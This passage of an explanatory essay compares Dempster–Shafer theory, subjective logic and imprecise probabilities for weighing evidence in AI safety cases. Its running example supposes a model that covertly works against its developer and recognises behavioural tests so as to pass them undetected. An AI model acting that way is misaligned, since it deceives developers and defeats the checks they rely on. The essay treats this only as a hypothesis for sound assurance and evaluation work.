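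*Reasoning with Belief Functions* (Pearl, 1990) shows why the two methods must agree on this. The plausibility a source gives each single possibility can serve as that possibility's likelihood. Clean tests give S a plausibility of 1 and not-S a plausibility of 0.2, which match the likelihoods in the common example. Under Dempster's rule these plausibilities multiply, just as independent likelihoods do. Support of p for a claim therefore corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 1/(1 − p), and Shafer's weight of evidence is the logarithm of that ratio.

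Pearl asked why anyone should use the more complicated method if multiplying likelihoods gives the same ratio. One answer is that different bodies of evidence can have the same ratio. Suppose a single test supports S with weight 0.85 and nothing opposes it. The likelihood ratio is again 6.67, and a Bayesian with an even prior again reports 0.87. In Dempster–Shafer theory, the single test gives belief 0.85 and plausibility 1, while the three conflicting findings give 0.86 and 0.92. The lower plausibility shows only faintly that some evidence opposes S, because rescaling has removed the 0.564. An assessor who wants readers to see the conflict should publish that figure too.

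Pearl's more serious point is that adding a prior removes the distinction. A prior of 0.5 is a mass function with 0.5 on S, 0.5 on not-S and nothing uncommitted. Combining it with any evidence by Dempster's rule also leaves nothing uncommitted, so belief and plausibility both become 0.87. Only someone who looks at the evidence before adding a prior can see the extra information.

### What an assessor gains by leaving out the prior

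Nobody has a record of how many past models of a new type covertly worked against their developers, so two assessors who agree about every test may still disagree about the prior. Belief functions can help here because they let the assessors publish the evidence they agree on without first agreeing on a prior.

The theory also distinguishes between the two assessors who would both write down 0.5. The one who has examined nothing puts all the mass on {S, not-S}, which gives S a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1. Suppose the other has five findings for S and five against, each with a weight of 0.5. Dempster's rule then gives S a belief of 0.49 and a plausibility of 0.51. One more finding for S with a weight of 0.5 would raise the first assessor's belief from 0 to 0.5, but the second's only from 0.49 to 0.66.

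Smets argues that no probability distribution can represent complete ignorance. In his example, three pieces of paper marked A, B and C each carry an unknown statement, and we know only that exactly one statement is true. The three deserve equal belief by symmetry. Smets adds that we have no reason to believe "A or B" more than C, and only a belief of zero in all of them satisfies both conditions. A Bayesian would reject the second condition, since "A or B" covers two of the three papers and would be the better bet. The argument works if belief means support from evidence rather than readiness to bet.

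Engineers have applied Dempster–Shafer theory to safety cases. *Assessing the Overall Sufficiency of Safety Arguments* (2013) describes a method in which a reviewer assigns each part of an argument one mass for being sufficient and another for being insufficient, then combines these masses into an overall judgement. If the reviewer has not yet examined a part, they can leave all of its mass uncommitted.

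Lohn similarly recommends that policymakers who ask for the probability of an AI catastrophe also ask how strong the evidence is that it will occur, and how strong the evidence is that it will not. The answer to the last question can greatly change the result. Suppose two independent experts are 15 and 20 per cent certain of catastrophe. Dempster's rule gives a combined belief in catastrophe of 0.32 if both experts leave the rest of their belief uncommitted, but only 0.042 if they are certain to that extent that no catastrophe will occur.

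Lohn also looks at a 2024 study by Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger and colleagues, in which a group of sceptics put the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 0.001 and a concerned group put it at 0.25. Lohn shows that these estimates, 250 times apart, are compatible with the same belief in catastrophe.

| Group | Belief in catastrophe | Belief in no catastrophe | Uncommitted | Plausibility of catastrophe | Probability |
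|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.5005 | 0.001 |
| Concerned | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 0.9985 | 0.25 |

On these figures, the groups agree about how strong the case for catastrophe is, but disagree about how strong the case against it is and how much they do not know. Debating the arguments for catastrophe would therefore not address their disagreement.

The figures depend on Lohn's method of converting belief into probability, which divides the belief in catastrophe by the sum of the two beliefs and ignores the uncommitted part. This is sensible for the die if the visible sides are a fair sample, but it works badly when all the evidence supports the same conclusion. Clean behavioural tests alone, for example, would give S a probability of 1. With relative plausibility instead, the masses in the table give probabilities of 0.33 for the sceptics and 0.50 for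 the concerned group, a much smaller difference.

Lohn's conclusion still holds under the new formula, but with different masses. A belief of 0.0005 in catastrophe fits both original probabilities under relative plausibility if the sceptics' belief in no catastrophe is 0.999 and the concerned group's is 0.667. The concerned group would then have substantial evidence against catastrophe, whereas Lohn's version gives it almost none. Only the groups could say which version is right, and nobody asked them. Lohn suspects that their beliefs did differ, because the concerned group pointed to cases in which a more intelligent species had driven others extinct, while the sceptics thought that sweeping changes tend to happen slowly.

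Lohn does not claim that people will estimate belief more accurately than probability. Analysts have had more practice with probability, though judging a source's reliability may sometimes be easier than judging whether its claim is true.

### Pearl's objection and the replies

Pearl objects that belief is the probability that the evidence proves a claim, rather than the probability that the claim is true. He calls it a "probability of provability". In the common example, the 0.86 is the probability that the working sources prove S, given that they do not contradict one another. Someone repairing a circuit needs the probability that a component is faulty, but belief gives the probability that the evidence rules out every other explanation. A developer deciding whether to release a model likewise needs the probability that it is unsafe, because an unsafe model does harm whether or not anyone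 could have proved it unsafe.

One of Pearl's examples shows how belief could mislead a decision-maker. Mary has made either a ham or a turkey sandwich, and she will pay Paul $1,000 if Peter guesses which. Peter chooses his guess by tossing a fair coin. Paul has a 50 per cent chance of winning whatever the filling, so it seems obvious that his chance is 50 per cent now. But his belief that he will win is zero, because while the filling is unknown, neither result of the toss guarantees a win. Learning the filling would raise his belief to 0.5, whether it was ham or turkey. If Paul acted on belief, he might therefore pay to learn the filling, even though knowing it would not change his chance of winning.

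Shafer replied in 1992 that the probability Pearl wants may not exist. Shafer has a record of witnesses like Betty but none of how often a tree has fallen when such a witness reports it, so he cannot calculate the probability that the tree fell. He concedes that Pearl's objection would be "very cogent" if there were evidence for all the probabilities in a full model. He also finds the word "provability" misleading. The 90 per cent applies to the whole class of witnesses, who report all sorts of things, so it does not mean that they will prove a tree has fallen on his car 90 per cent of the time.

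Smets defends the theory by separating belief from betting. In the murder case, a Bayesian with an even prior would add half of the uncommitted 0.3 to the witness's 0.7 and put the probability that the killer is male at 0.85. Smets accepts only the 0.7 as justified by evidence. The other 0.15 would be relevant if someone had picked the killer at random from a half-male population, but killers are not chosen that way. When someone must make a decision, Smets converts the belief function into probabilities, which serve only for that decision and do not represent the person's beliefs.

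In *Rejoinder to Comments on "Reasoning With Belief Functions"*, Pearl was not persuaded, arguing that if the decision needs ordinary probabilities anyway, someone has to show that using belief functions until then improves the decision. Smets's conversion to probabilities also does not rule out choices like paying to learn the filling. Yet Pearl had already granted that belief functions suit the way people report evidence. A colleague who says "I think it's true, but I'm only 20 per cent sure" expects listeners to become more confident, not to lower their estimate to 0.2. A belief function records the remark directly as support of 0.2, while a Bayesian has to translate it into a likelihood ratio of 1.25.

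Shafer's reply is strongest when the reliability of the sources is better known than the claim itself. He has a record for witnesses like Betty, but the 0.80 for the behavioural tests in the common example has no such record. A developer could build such a record by deliberately training models to work against the developer and counting how many the tests caught. Until then, the weights are as much a matter of judgement as the prior the theory avoids. Pearl's own suggestion seems the most useful for a release decision. He proposes using belief functions to describe the evidence, then converting them into likelihoods and adding an explicit prior.

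### Why the two numbers are not always bounds

Belief and plausibility can sometimes be read as the lowest and highest values that the probability could have. This is correct for the die, where the chance of a star lies between 1/6 and 4/6 whatever is on the unseen sides. In *Tackling uncertainty in security assessment of critical infrastructures*, Misuri, Khakzad and colleagues (2018) used the two numbers as pessimistic and optimistic estimates. When they calculated forward from causes to outcomes, they found the results substantially equivalent to those of a method based on sets of probabilities, but they had to switch to that method to update on new evidence.

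Belief and plausibility can no longer be read as bounds on a probability after updating. In a puzzle that Pearl uses, one of three prisoners will be executed, each with probability 1/3. The first prisoner asks the jailer to name one of the other two who will go free, and the jailer names the second. If the first prisoner is the condemned one, the jailer could have named either of the others, and nobody knows how he would choose. The probability that the first prisoner will die could therefore be anything from 0 to 1/2. But Dempster's rule gives a belief and a plausibility of exactly 1/2, as if it were known how the jailer would choose.

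Shafer answers that the rule does not apply here. He argues that the jailer always gives an answer that leaves the first prisoner in danger, and that this biased choice violates the independence condition. Careless Bayesian conditioning also goes wrong in this puzzle. Pearl asked for a precise test that would forbid the rule in this case but permit it in practical ones. Shafer and Pearl largely agree about the bounds. Shafer introduced the term "belief function" partly to stop people from reading the numbers as bounds, and he insists that in Betty's case there is no underlying probability to bound.

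Belief can exceed the Bayesian probability of safety even in the common example of clean behavioural tests. If the tests have a 0.80 chance of working, a clean result gives a belief of 0.8 in S, the claim that the model is safe, but a Bayesian with a prior of 0.1 for S ends at 0.36. To someone who already thinks the model is probably unsafe, a clean result suggests that the tests are broken, and the chance that they work falls from 0.80 to 0.29. Dempster's rule leaves it at 0.80. Belief would be a true lower bound only if 0.80 were the chance that the tests work given that they came back clean, and an assessor cannot judge that without some view of how likely the model was to be safe.

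Given all three findings, the same Bayesian assigns S a probability of 0.43, far below the range from 0.86 to 0.92. The probability falls inside that range only if the prior is between about 0.48 and 0.63, so a reader who treats 0.86 and 0.92 as bounds on the probability of S is assuming such a prior.

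## Subjective logic, which turns counts of evidence into opinions

Subjective logic keeps the uncommitted weight of Dempster–Shafer theory but sets its size by the amount of evidence. The uncommitted share falls from most of the weight after a few observations to almost none after thousands. If the evidence for a claim doesn't come from trials, the assessor has to judge how many trials that evidence is worth.

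The computer scientist Audun Jøsang developed subjective logic in the late 1990s and gave an early account of it in *A Logic for Uncertain Probabilities*. Its basic unit, the opinion, consists of belief (b), disbelief (d) and uncertainty (u), which add up to one, and a base rate (a). The base rate is the probability the assessor would give the claim without any evidence, usually 0.5 for a claim that is either true or false.

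### From counts to opinions

Suppose an assessor has made r observations in favour of a claim and s against it. The opinion is then

b = r / N,  d = s / N,  u = W / N

where N is the number of observations plus W. The prior weight W sets how quickly uncertainty shrinks and is usually 2. For the system that succeeded in 9 trials out of 10, the opinion is (0.75, 0.08, 0.17). For the one that succeeded in 900 out of 1,000, it is (0.898, 0.100, 0.002). The two had the same success rate, but the uncertainty now shows which has the longer record.

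To get a single number, the expected probability, the assessor multiplies the uncertainty by the base rate and adds the result to the belief. This sum, b + a × u, is 0.83 for the short record and 0.90 for the long one.

Every opinion also corresponds to a beta distribution, a curve showing how plausible each possible success rate is. Its two parameters are r + aW and s + (1 − a)W, and its mean is the expected probability. With W = 2 and a base rate of 0.5, the curve is flat before any evidence arrives and narrows as evidence accumulates. An opinion is therefore shorthand for the distribution that a Bayesian would use for an unknown rate. (Opinions about more than two possibilities use the Dirichlet distribution, a generalisation of the beta. *CUBICS* (2026) uses such opinions to estimate the performance of machine-learning components that affect safety.)

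In *Subjective Logic*, Jøsang (2013) draws opinions as points in a triangle. The base corners are complete belief and complete disbelief, and the top corner is complete uncertainty. New evidence moves the point down, towards belief or disbelief. To find the expected probability, the assessor draws a line from the point to the base, parallel to the line from the top corner to the base rate.

Experts who dislike giving numbers can use words instead. Jøsang suggests a grid with nine grades of likelihood and five of certainty, where each cell matches a region of the triangle. A developer could then call a danger "unlikely" and the judgement "very uncertain", whereas a single word such as "low" would leave out how certain the judgement is.

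### Three ways to fuse opinions

Fusion combines several opinions about the same claim, and the right operator depends on how far their evidence overlaps.

Cumulative fusion adds the counts, so it is correct only if the sources have separate evidence. Averaging fusion takes the mean of the counts. According to *Cumulative and Averaging Fission of Beliefs* (2007), it suits two observers who assessed the same evidence and perhaps interpreted it differently. Weighted fusion also assumes that the sources depend on one another, but it gives more influence to sources with less uncertainty. An assessor can also reverse a fusion, for example to remove an audit later found to be faulty.

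In the common example, the clean behavioural tests (A) give the opinion (0.80, 0, 0.20), which is equivalent to 8 favourable observations. The clean audit (B) is equivalent to 4.67 favourable observations, and the probe's alarm (C) is equivalent to 3 unfavourable ones. Adding them gives 12.67 observations for S and 3 against.

| Method of combination | Belief in S | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Expected probability |
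|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative fusion of A, B and C | 0.72 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Averaging of A and B, then cumulative fusion with C | 0.56 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.65 |
| Dempster's rule | 0.86 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.89 |

If A and B overlap because both observe behaviour, the second row is more appropriate. Averaging reduces their combined 12.67 observations to 6.33, so the alarm counts for more. Weighted fusion of A and B would give almost the same result as averaging, since their uncertainties are similar.

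Averaging is a crude correction, however. A alone has an expected probability of 0.90, but averaging it with B lowers this to 0.88, even though B also favours S. A second clean result that added nothing new should have left the figure at 0.90. The evidence from the behavioural tests and the audit probably overlaps partly, whereas cumulative fusion assumes no overlap and averaging assumes complete overlap.

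### Why Dempster's rule gives a different answer

Jøsang's *The Cumulative Rule for Belief Fusion* explains the difference with two sensors that monitor a factory at different times. Each reports a belief of 0.99 that the process makes correct parts, with an uncertainty of 0.01. If these figures stand for counts, each sensor has seen 198 correct parts and no faulty ones. Together they have seen 396 correct parts, so the cumulative rule halves the uncertainty to 0.005. Dempster's rule multiplies the uncertainties and gets 0.0001, which corresponds to nearly 20,000 correct parts.

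Both calculations are valid, but they interpret the 0.01 differently. Dempster's rule treats it as the chance that a witness is unreliable, so two independent witnesses are both unreliable only one time in 10,000. Cumulative fusion treats it as an indication of how much evidence the sensor has collected. For the same reason, the joint uncertainty of A and B in the common example is 0.14 under cumulative fusion and 0.06 under Dempster's rule.

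The two rules also treat conflict differently. A factory can make both correct and faulty parts, so a faulty part does not contradict a correct one, and cumulative fusion counts both. Dempster's rule discards combinations in which the evidence for S and the evidence against it are both right. Disbelief in S is therefore 0.17 under cumulative fusion but only 0.08 under Dempster's rule, so cumulative fusion makes the evidence against the model easier to see.

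But S is more like a witness's claim than a factory's output, because there is no rate to estimate from the counts. This matters most when the assessor has a strong prior. Lowering the base rate of S from 0.5 to 0.1 reduces the expected probability only from 0.77 to 0.73, because the base rate affects only the uncertain part of the opinion. With the same prior, the Bayesian calculation gave S a probability of 0.43.

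Subjective logic has a variant for claims of this kind. Van der Heijden, Kopp and Kargl (2018), in *Multi-Source Fusion Operations in Subjective Logic*, distinguish opinions that record observations from those that represent knowledge. For the latter, they recommend fusing all the opinions cumulatively and then, when a decision is needed, converting as much belief and disbelief into uncertainty as possible without changing the expected probability. This turns (0.72, 0.17, 0.11) into (0.55, 0, 0.45). The result expresses more uncertainty, but a single, fairly weak favourable source would give the same opinion, so the alarm is no longer visible. A developer who uses this variant should also publish the opinion from before the conversion.

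Both versions show ignorance clearly. An assessor who has examined nothing has the opinion (0, 0, 1). An assessor with five findings for S and five against, each with a weight of 0.5, has the opinion (0.45, 0.45, 0.09) under cumulative fusion. Both opinions have an expected probability of 0.5, but the conversion would turn the second opinion into (0, 0, 1) too.

### Carrying opinions through an argument

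A safety case needs more than fusion, because its evidence usually supports sub-claims, which in turn support the main claim.

Discounting applies when evidence comes from a source the assessor does not fully trust. In the simplest version, the assessor multiplies the source's belief and disbelief by their own belief that the source is reliable, and the rest becomes uncertainty. If a developer's opinion of the auditing model is (0.5, 0, 0.5), the audit's belief of 0.70 falls to 0.35. The equivalent evidence falls from 4.67 observations to 1.08, so halving the belief removes more than three quarters of the evidence. This assumes that trust in the source does not depend on what it reports. Jøsang describes two other versions. One also counts part of the assessor's uncertainty about the source as trust, in proportion to the base rate, which would leave 2.21 observations here. The other treats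 a distrusted source as likely to report the opposite of the truth.

Conjunction combines opinions on two claims into an opinion on whether both are true, assuming that the claims are independent. Their expected probabilities multiply. If each claim has the opinion (0.80, 0.10, 0.10), the conjunction has (0.69, 0.19, 0.12), with an expected probability of 0.72. The base rates also multiply, from 0.5 each to 0.25. An assessor who knows nothing about ten claims, each with a base rate of 0.5, is therefore completely uncertain whether all ten are true, but gives this an expected probability of about 0.001. That is reasonable for ten coin tosses, but in a safety case the low figure would come entirely from the conventional base rate of 0.5.

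Conditional deduction derives an opinion about a conclusion C from an opinion about a premise P. The assessor must also supply an opinion about C if P is true and another if P is false. The expected probability follows the ordinary rule:

E(C) = E(P) × E(C given P) + E(not-P) × E(C given not-P)

The premise and conclusion need not be independent, since the two conditional opinions describe how one depends on the other.

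Jøsang acknowledges that operators involving multiplication always give the correct expected probability but may only approximate the spread of the distribution. For the two claims above, the standard deviation of the conjunction is 0.105 by his rule and 0.094 by exact calculation. The error is small here, but it affects the second-order uncertainty that the method is meant to track, and analysing a long argument means using these operators many times.

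### An operator for every link

*Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, May 2026) proposes a way to calculate confidence across a whole safety argument. The method assigns an opinion to every claim, assumption and piece of evidence, and an operator to every link. Conditional deduction links evidence to a claim. Conjunction combines claims that must all hold, disjunction combines claims of which one is enough, and fusion combines several sources for one claim. If a claim holds only under some assumption, the assessor can either keep the assumption explicit up to the top of the argument or use deduction to include the doubt about it in the calculation.

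Their example has a main claim that rests on two sub-claims, both of which must hold. The first sub-claim has one item of evidence and a second line of support that nobody has developed. The second holds if either of two safety measures works, and there is one item of evidence for each measure. For every supporting link, they assumed that the opinion about the conclusion is (0.95, 0, 0.05) if the premise is true and complete disbelief if the premise is false. They then tried three sets of evidence.

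| Opinions about the three items of evidence | Resulting opinion about the main claim |
|---|---|
| Complete uncertainty about all three | (0, 0, 1) |
| Complete belief in all three | (0.86, 0, 0.14) |
| (0.9, 0, 0.1), (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | (0.74, 0.05, 0.21) |

The last row illustrates the best argument for subjective logic, which is that it can show why a claim falls short when a single probability would not. No item of evidence has an uncertainty above 0.1, but the main claim has 0.21 because each step of inference adds some doubt. The disbelief of 0.3 in one item has little effect because the other safety measure would be enough on its own. The claim therefore falls short mainly for lack of support rather than because of evidence against it, so the developer should strengthen the argument before redesigning the system.

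Much of the uncertainty comes from the opinions that Herd and colleagues assigned to the links. In the middle row, these opinions leave an uncertainty of 0.14 even with perfect evidence. They are assumptions, and just three items of evidence required six supporting links and so twelve conditional opinions. Herd and colleagues recognise that the burden grows with the size of the argument.

They also say that cumulative fusion and conjunction assume independence, an assumption that is "often violated", for example when several metrics use the same dataset or AI model. By independence they mean that the sources draw on separate bodies of information. Separate information would still not be enough for the common example, because a model that recognised tests could mislead both the behavioural tests and the audit even if they used entirely different transcripts.

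### Adding reasons for doubt

Engineers often challenge a safety argument with defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the reasoning. In *Integrating Defeaters into Subjective Logic-Based Quantitative Assurance Arguments*, Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2025) assigned opinions to defeaters, so that a defeater could weaken a claim by degrees instead of either refuting it or leaving it unchanged. They introduced a sceptical challenger operator, which turns belief in the target into uncertainty, and a refuting challenger operator, which turns it into disbelief. The refuting operator is the right one for a confirmed case of sabotage, but evidence that a model can recognise tests needs the sceptical operator, because it makes clean test results less informative without showing that the model is unsafe.

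Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, applied the refuting version to a simulated car that detects traffic cones. They monitored the detector in windows of ten frames and counted a violation whenever it missed at least half of the nearby cones in a frame. Cumulative fusion raised belief in the detector slowly while it worked, and the refuting challenger cut belief at once after a violation. They chose this over a Bayesian update because they wanted a prompt warning more than an exact probability. The resulting belief therefore partly reflects a safety policy and is not a plain estimate of how often the detector works.

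### How much the analyst decides

Van der Heijden and colleagues combined the same three opinions, with expected probabilities of 0.40, 0.60 and 0.80, with each of six fusion operators. Depending on the operator, the expected probability of the result varied only from 0.67 to 0.78, but the uncertainty, which is meant to show how firm the estimate is, varied from 0.08 to 0.56.

The order in which an assessor combines sources can also change the result. If the assessor averages two of A, B and C, then averages the result with the third, the expected probability of S ranges from 0.63 to 0.78, depending on which source comes last. Averaging all three at once gives 0.72. Van der Heijden and colleagues avoid the problem by defining operators that take all the sources together, but an assessor must still decide which operator fits.

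The prior weight is also a convention. Jøsang defends W = 2 because it gives a flat distribution for a claim with two possible answers. He also points out that cumulative fusion gives the same result for any W if all the inputs are already opinions. But W matters when an assessor combines real counts with expert judgement, because it determines how many trials the judgement counts as. An expert's opinion of (0.80, 0, 0.20) is equivalent to 8 successful trials if W is 2 and 40 if W is 10, and nothing about the expert determines which value of W is right.

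Real counts, by contrast, can make an opinion look much too firm. Before the simulation, the cone detector had found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives an uncertainty of only 0.0008. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues added more uncertainty by hand because they did not know how good the dataset was. The formula had measured uncertainty about the detector's success rate on that dataset, but the safety claim was about its performance on the road.

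The gap is wider for a claim like S. If the developer ran 1,000 behavioural tests, all clean, and entered each as an observation in favour of S, cumulative fusion with the audit and the alarm would give S an expected probability of 0.996. The probe's alarm would barely affect the result, even though a model that recognised the tests would have passed all 1,000.

There is little independent evidence that such calculations are reliable. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) note in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* that other researchers who tried to reproduce the worked examples of earlier methods mostly failed or got implausible results.

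Opinions are easier to justify when the claim is about a rate. Suppose a developer trained 20 models to work covertly against it and the behavioural tests caught 17. The opinion that the tests catch such a model would be (0.77, 0.14, 0.09), and nobody would have to guess how many observations an expert's judgement is worth. The developer could then use that catch rate, with its uncertainty, to work out how much a clean result should change its confidence in S, as long as the trained models resemble the ones it is worried about.

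## Imprecise probabilities, which use a range instead of one number

Without such trained models, a developer has no measured catch rate, but may still know that some values are too high and others too low. Imprecise probabilities let an assessor state those limits and calculate with every value between them. The result is a range for the claim's probability, such as 0.46 to 0.94.

### Credal sets, and their ends as prices

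A credal set is a set of probability distributions used in place of a single one. The lower probability of a claim is the smallest value that any distribution in the set gives it, and the upper probability is the largest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee whose members each have a definite opinion about everything but may disagree.

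An assessor can build a credal set from comparisons of likelihood alone. *Towards a Unified Theory of Imprecise Probability* (Walley, 1999) gives the example of a football match. Someone judges that the home team is no more likely to win than not, that a win is at least as likely as a draw, and that a draw is at least as likely as a defeat. The distributions that satisfy all three judgements give a win a probability between 1/3 and 1/2, a draw between 1/4 and 1/2, and a defeat between 0 and 1/3.

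Words can also set limits. Misuri and colleagues describe a scale of Walley's on which "very unlikely" means a probability of at most 0.25 and "quite probable" means at least 0.6. (A developer who calls a catastrophic flaw "very unlikely" presumably means much less than one chance in four, so a safety case would need its own scale.)

The ends of the ranges contain less information than the set of distributions. Suppose the football fan hears that the home team did not lose. By the second judgement, a win is still at least as likely as a draw, so its probability is at least 1/2. Someone who kept only the three ranges would have to allow distributions that violate that judgement, such as 1/3 for a win, 1/2 for a draw and 1/6 for a defeat. The lower probability of a win would then be 2/5.

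Walley interprets the two ends of the range as prices for a ticket that pays £1 if S is true. The lower probability is the most the assessor would pay for the ticket, and the upper probability is the least they would sell it for. With a range of 0.46 to 0.94, they would buy at 46p or less, sell at 94p or more, and refuse to trade at any price in between. De Finetti's betting argument for single probabilities assumes that anyone who refuses to buy at a given price will sell at it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal appendix*, C. A. B. Smith questioned this assumption in 1961, and Walley later built a full theory without it.

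The prices must still be consistent. Someone who would accept either of two bets must accept both together, and nobody may accept a bet that always loses. A person who would pay 60p for a ticket on S and 60p for a ticket on not-S breaks these rules, because the pair costs £1.20 and always pays £1. Buying prices are consistent exactly when there is a single set of probability distributions for which each price equals the ticket's lowest expected payout, so the betting approach also leads to credal sets.

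### Updating the set, and why Dempster's rule differs

The assessor updates a credal set by dropping any distribution that gave the evidence zero probability and applying Bayes' rule to each of the rest. The new lower and upper probabilities of a claim are the smallest and largest probabilities that the updated distributions give it.

Every belief function in Dempster–Shafer theory gives the lower probabilities of some credal set, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* notes. In the common example, the clean behavioural tests gave S a belief of 0.8 and a plausibility of 1, which matches the set of all distributions that give S a probability between 0.8 and 1.

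Some lower probabilities are not belief functions, as Walley shows with two tosses of a coin. Heads has a probability of 1/2 on each toss, but the second result may depend on the first in any way. For instance, someone might place the coin to match the first result or to show the opposite. The lower probability of at least one head is 1/2, which occurs if the tosses always match, and the lower probability of two heads is 0, which occurs if they never match. For a belief function, these two numbers would have to add up to at least 1, the sum of the beliefs in heads on each toss. Their sum is only 1/2, so no belief function can describe the tosses.

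A belief function and a credal set that agree at the start can give different answers once evidence arrives. In the puzzle of the three prisoners, updating the set gave the first prisoner a chance of death between 0 and 1/2, while Dempster's rule gave exactly 1/2. The set contains a distribution for every probability t that the jailer names the second prisoner if the first is condemned. Once the jailer has named the second, the first prisoner's chance of death is t / (1 + t). Updating the set keeps every value of t from 0 to 1, while Dempster's rule gives the answer for t = 1, the value that makes the jailer's statement most probable. In effect, Dempster's rule keeps only the distributions that gave the observation its highest probability, although the observation does not rule out the others.

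Unlike Dempster's rule, updating a credal set also requires at least a range for the prior and for the likelihoods.

### The range for the common example

Suppose the assessor is willing to say only that the prior for S is between 0.3 and 0.7, and that an unsafe model has a chance r of between 0 and 0.2 of recognising the tests. The separate pass rates for unsafe models stay at 0.2 for the behavioural tests (A) and 0.3 for the audit (B). An unsafe model then passes both with probability

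r + (0.2 − r)(0.3 − r) / (1 − r)

This probability rises from 0.06 when r is 0 to 0.2 when r is 0.2. The likelihood ratio of all three findings, including the probe's alarm (C), is 0.4 divided by this probability, so the ratio falls from 6.67 to 2.

| Probability of S after A, B and C | Prior 0.3 | Prior 0.5 | Prior 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unsafe model recognises the tests | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
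| 20 per cent of unsafe models recognise them | 0.46 | 0.67 | 0.82 |

The range for S is therefore 0.46 to 0.94. It includes the two Bayesian networks' results, 0.87 and 0.72, because each comes from one choice of prior and r.

Uncertainty about the prior adds more to the width than uncertainty about test recognition does. The prior odds vary by a factor of 5.4 across their range, while the likelihood ratio varies by a factor of 3.3. Fixing the prior at 0.5 would cut the width from 0.48 to 0.20. Fixing r would leave a width between 0.20 and 0.36, depending on the value of r.

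Test recognition is much easier to study than the share of comparable models that turned out to be safe, which nobody has recorded. If a developer trained 60 models to work covertly against it and none could recognise the tests, it could be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 5 per cent of such models can. That would put r between 0 and 0.05 and give a range of 0.66 to 0.94, as long as the trained models resemble the ones that might arise by accident.

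More clean tests of the same kind would widen the range. The upper end would approach 1, but the lower end would stay at 0.46 because, if r is 0.2, every unsafe model that passes does so by recognising the tests. Evidence that did not depend on test recognition would help far more. One such result with a likelihood ratio of 10 in favour of S would move the range to between 0.90 and 0.99, even if the assessor learned nothing more about the prior or r.

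The lower end holds even if test recognition is not the real link between A and B. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, however two events are related, the probability that both occur cannot exceed the smaller of their separate probabilities, or be less than zero or their sum minus one, whichever is larger. An unsafe model therefore passes both A and B at most 20 per cent of the time. So 0.46 is the worst case for any dependence between A and B, provided that the prior is at least 0.3 and the alarm is independent of both.

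In this example, the range was wider after three findings (0.48) than before the assessor had any evidence (0.40), so the width of a range is not a reliable measure of how little evidence there is. The clean behavioural tests narrowed the range to between 0.68 and 0.92. The clean audit raised only the upper end, to 0.97, because the audit might have repeated the tests' mistake. The alarm then lowered both ends, but the lower end by much more.

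The range also doesn't distinguish an assessor who has examined nothing from one who has five findings for S and five equally strong findings against it. If both start from 0.3 to 0.7, the ten likelihood ratios cancel out and both still report 0.3 to 0.7. Starting from 0 to 1 would not help, because no ordinary evidence could narrow that range. Credal sets do better when there is a rate to learn. For example, an assessor could start with a wide range for the chance that a bent coin lands heads, and a hundred tosses would narrow it even if half were tails.

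Calculating a range also takes more work than calculating a single probability. In the common example, checking the highest and lowest values of two inputs is enough. Misuri and colleagues used a credal network, a Bayesian network with sets of probabilities in its tables, to assess how vulnerable an industrial plant was to attack. Finding the exact ends of a range in a credal network means searching every combination of extreme values in the tables, and no efficient method is known for large networks in general.

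### Why precision should match the evidence

Defenders of single probabilities accept that people cannot state their own probabilities exactly, just as physicists cannot measure a length exactly. On this view, a range contains one correct but unknown number, the probability that the person really holds or ought to hold. The philosopher Isaac Levi disagreed in *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment* (1985), arguing that the evidence may not support any one number. He thought that even someone with perfect self-knowledge and unlimited computing power should then refuse to give one, because it would be "unwarranted and arbitrary".

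The philosopher James Joyce makes a similar argument, calling imprecise degrees of belief "the proper response to unspecific evidence". Adam Elga quotes this passage in *Subjective probabilities should be sharp* and opposes it, arguing that people with ranges cannot choose sensibly over a series of bets. Yet one of Elga's own examples shows the appeal of Joyce's view. A stranger takes a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. It's hard to see why 0.4 would be a better probability than 0.3 that the next object will be toothpaste. Walley concludes more generally, in a 1991 book on imprecise probabilities quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that when there is little information, even very clever reasoning may not find a most probable hypothesis.

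The prior for S is closer to the stranger's bag than to a coin. A developer who enters 0.5 may be following a convention, but readers of the final figure cannot distinguish that 0.5 from a prior based on hundreds of earlier models.

Levi also used sets to represent disagreement. Suppose two reviewers agree that two safeguards fail independently, but one gives each safeguard a 1/3 chance of failing and the other gives each a 2/3 chance. If a developer averages their opinions, each safeguard has a 1/2 chance of failing, but the chance that both fail is 5/18 rather than the 1/4 it would be if the failures were independent. The average therefore implies a link between the safeguards that neither reviewer believes in. A set containing just the two opinions avoids this problem, but Levi's version does not because he required a set to include every weighted average of its members.

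The standard example used to argue for ranges is an urn that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. It holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball at random. In Levi's version, each winning bet pays $100.

| Bet | Wins if the ball is | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| I | red | $33 |
| II | black | $0 to $67 |
| III | red or yellow | $33 to $100 |
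| IV | black or yellow | $67 |

Many people prefer I to II and also IV to III. No single probability distribution can justify both choices by expected value. Preferring I to II means treating red as more probable than black, while preferring IV to III means treating black as more probable than red, since yellow wins in both III and IV. With a credal set, red has a probability of 1/3 and black's is between 0 and 2/3. Some distributions in the set favour each bet, so expected value does not settle either choice. Levi allows people to then choose by comparing worst cases, which favours I and IV.

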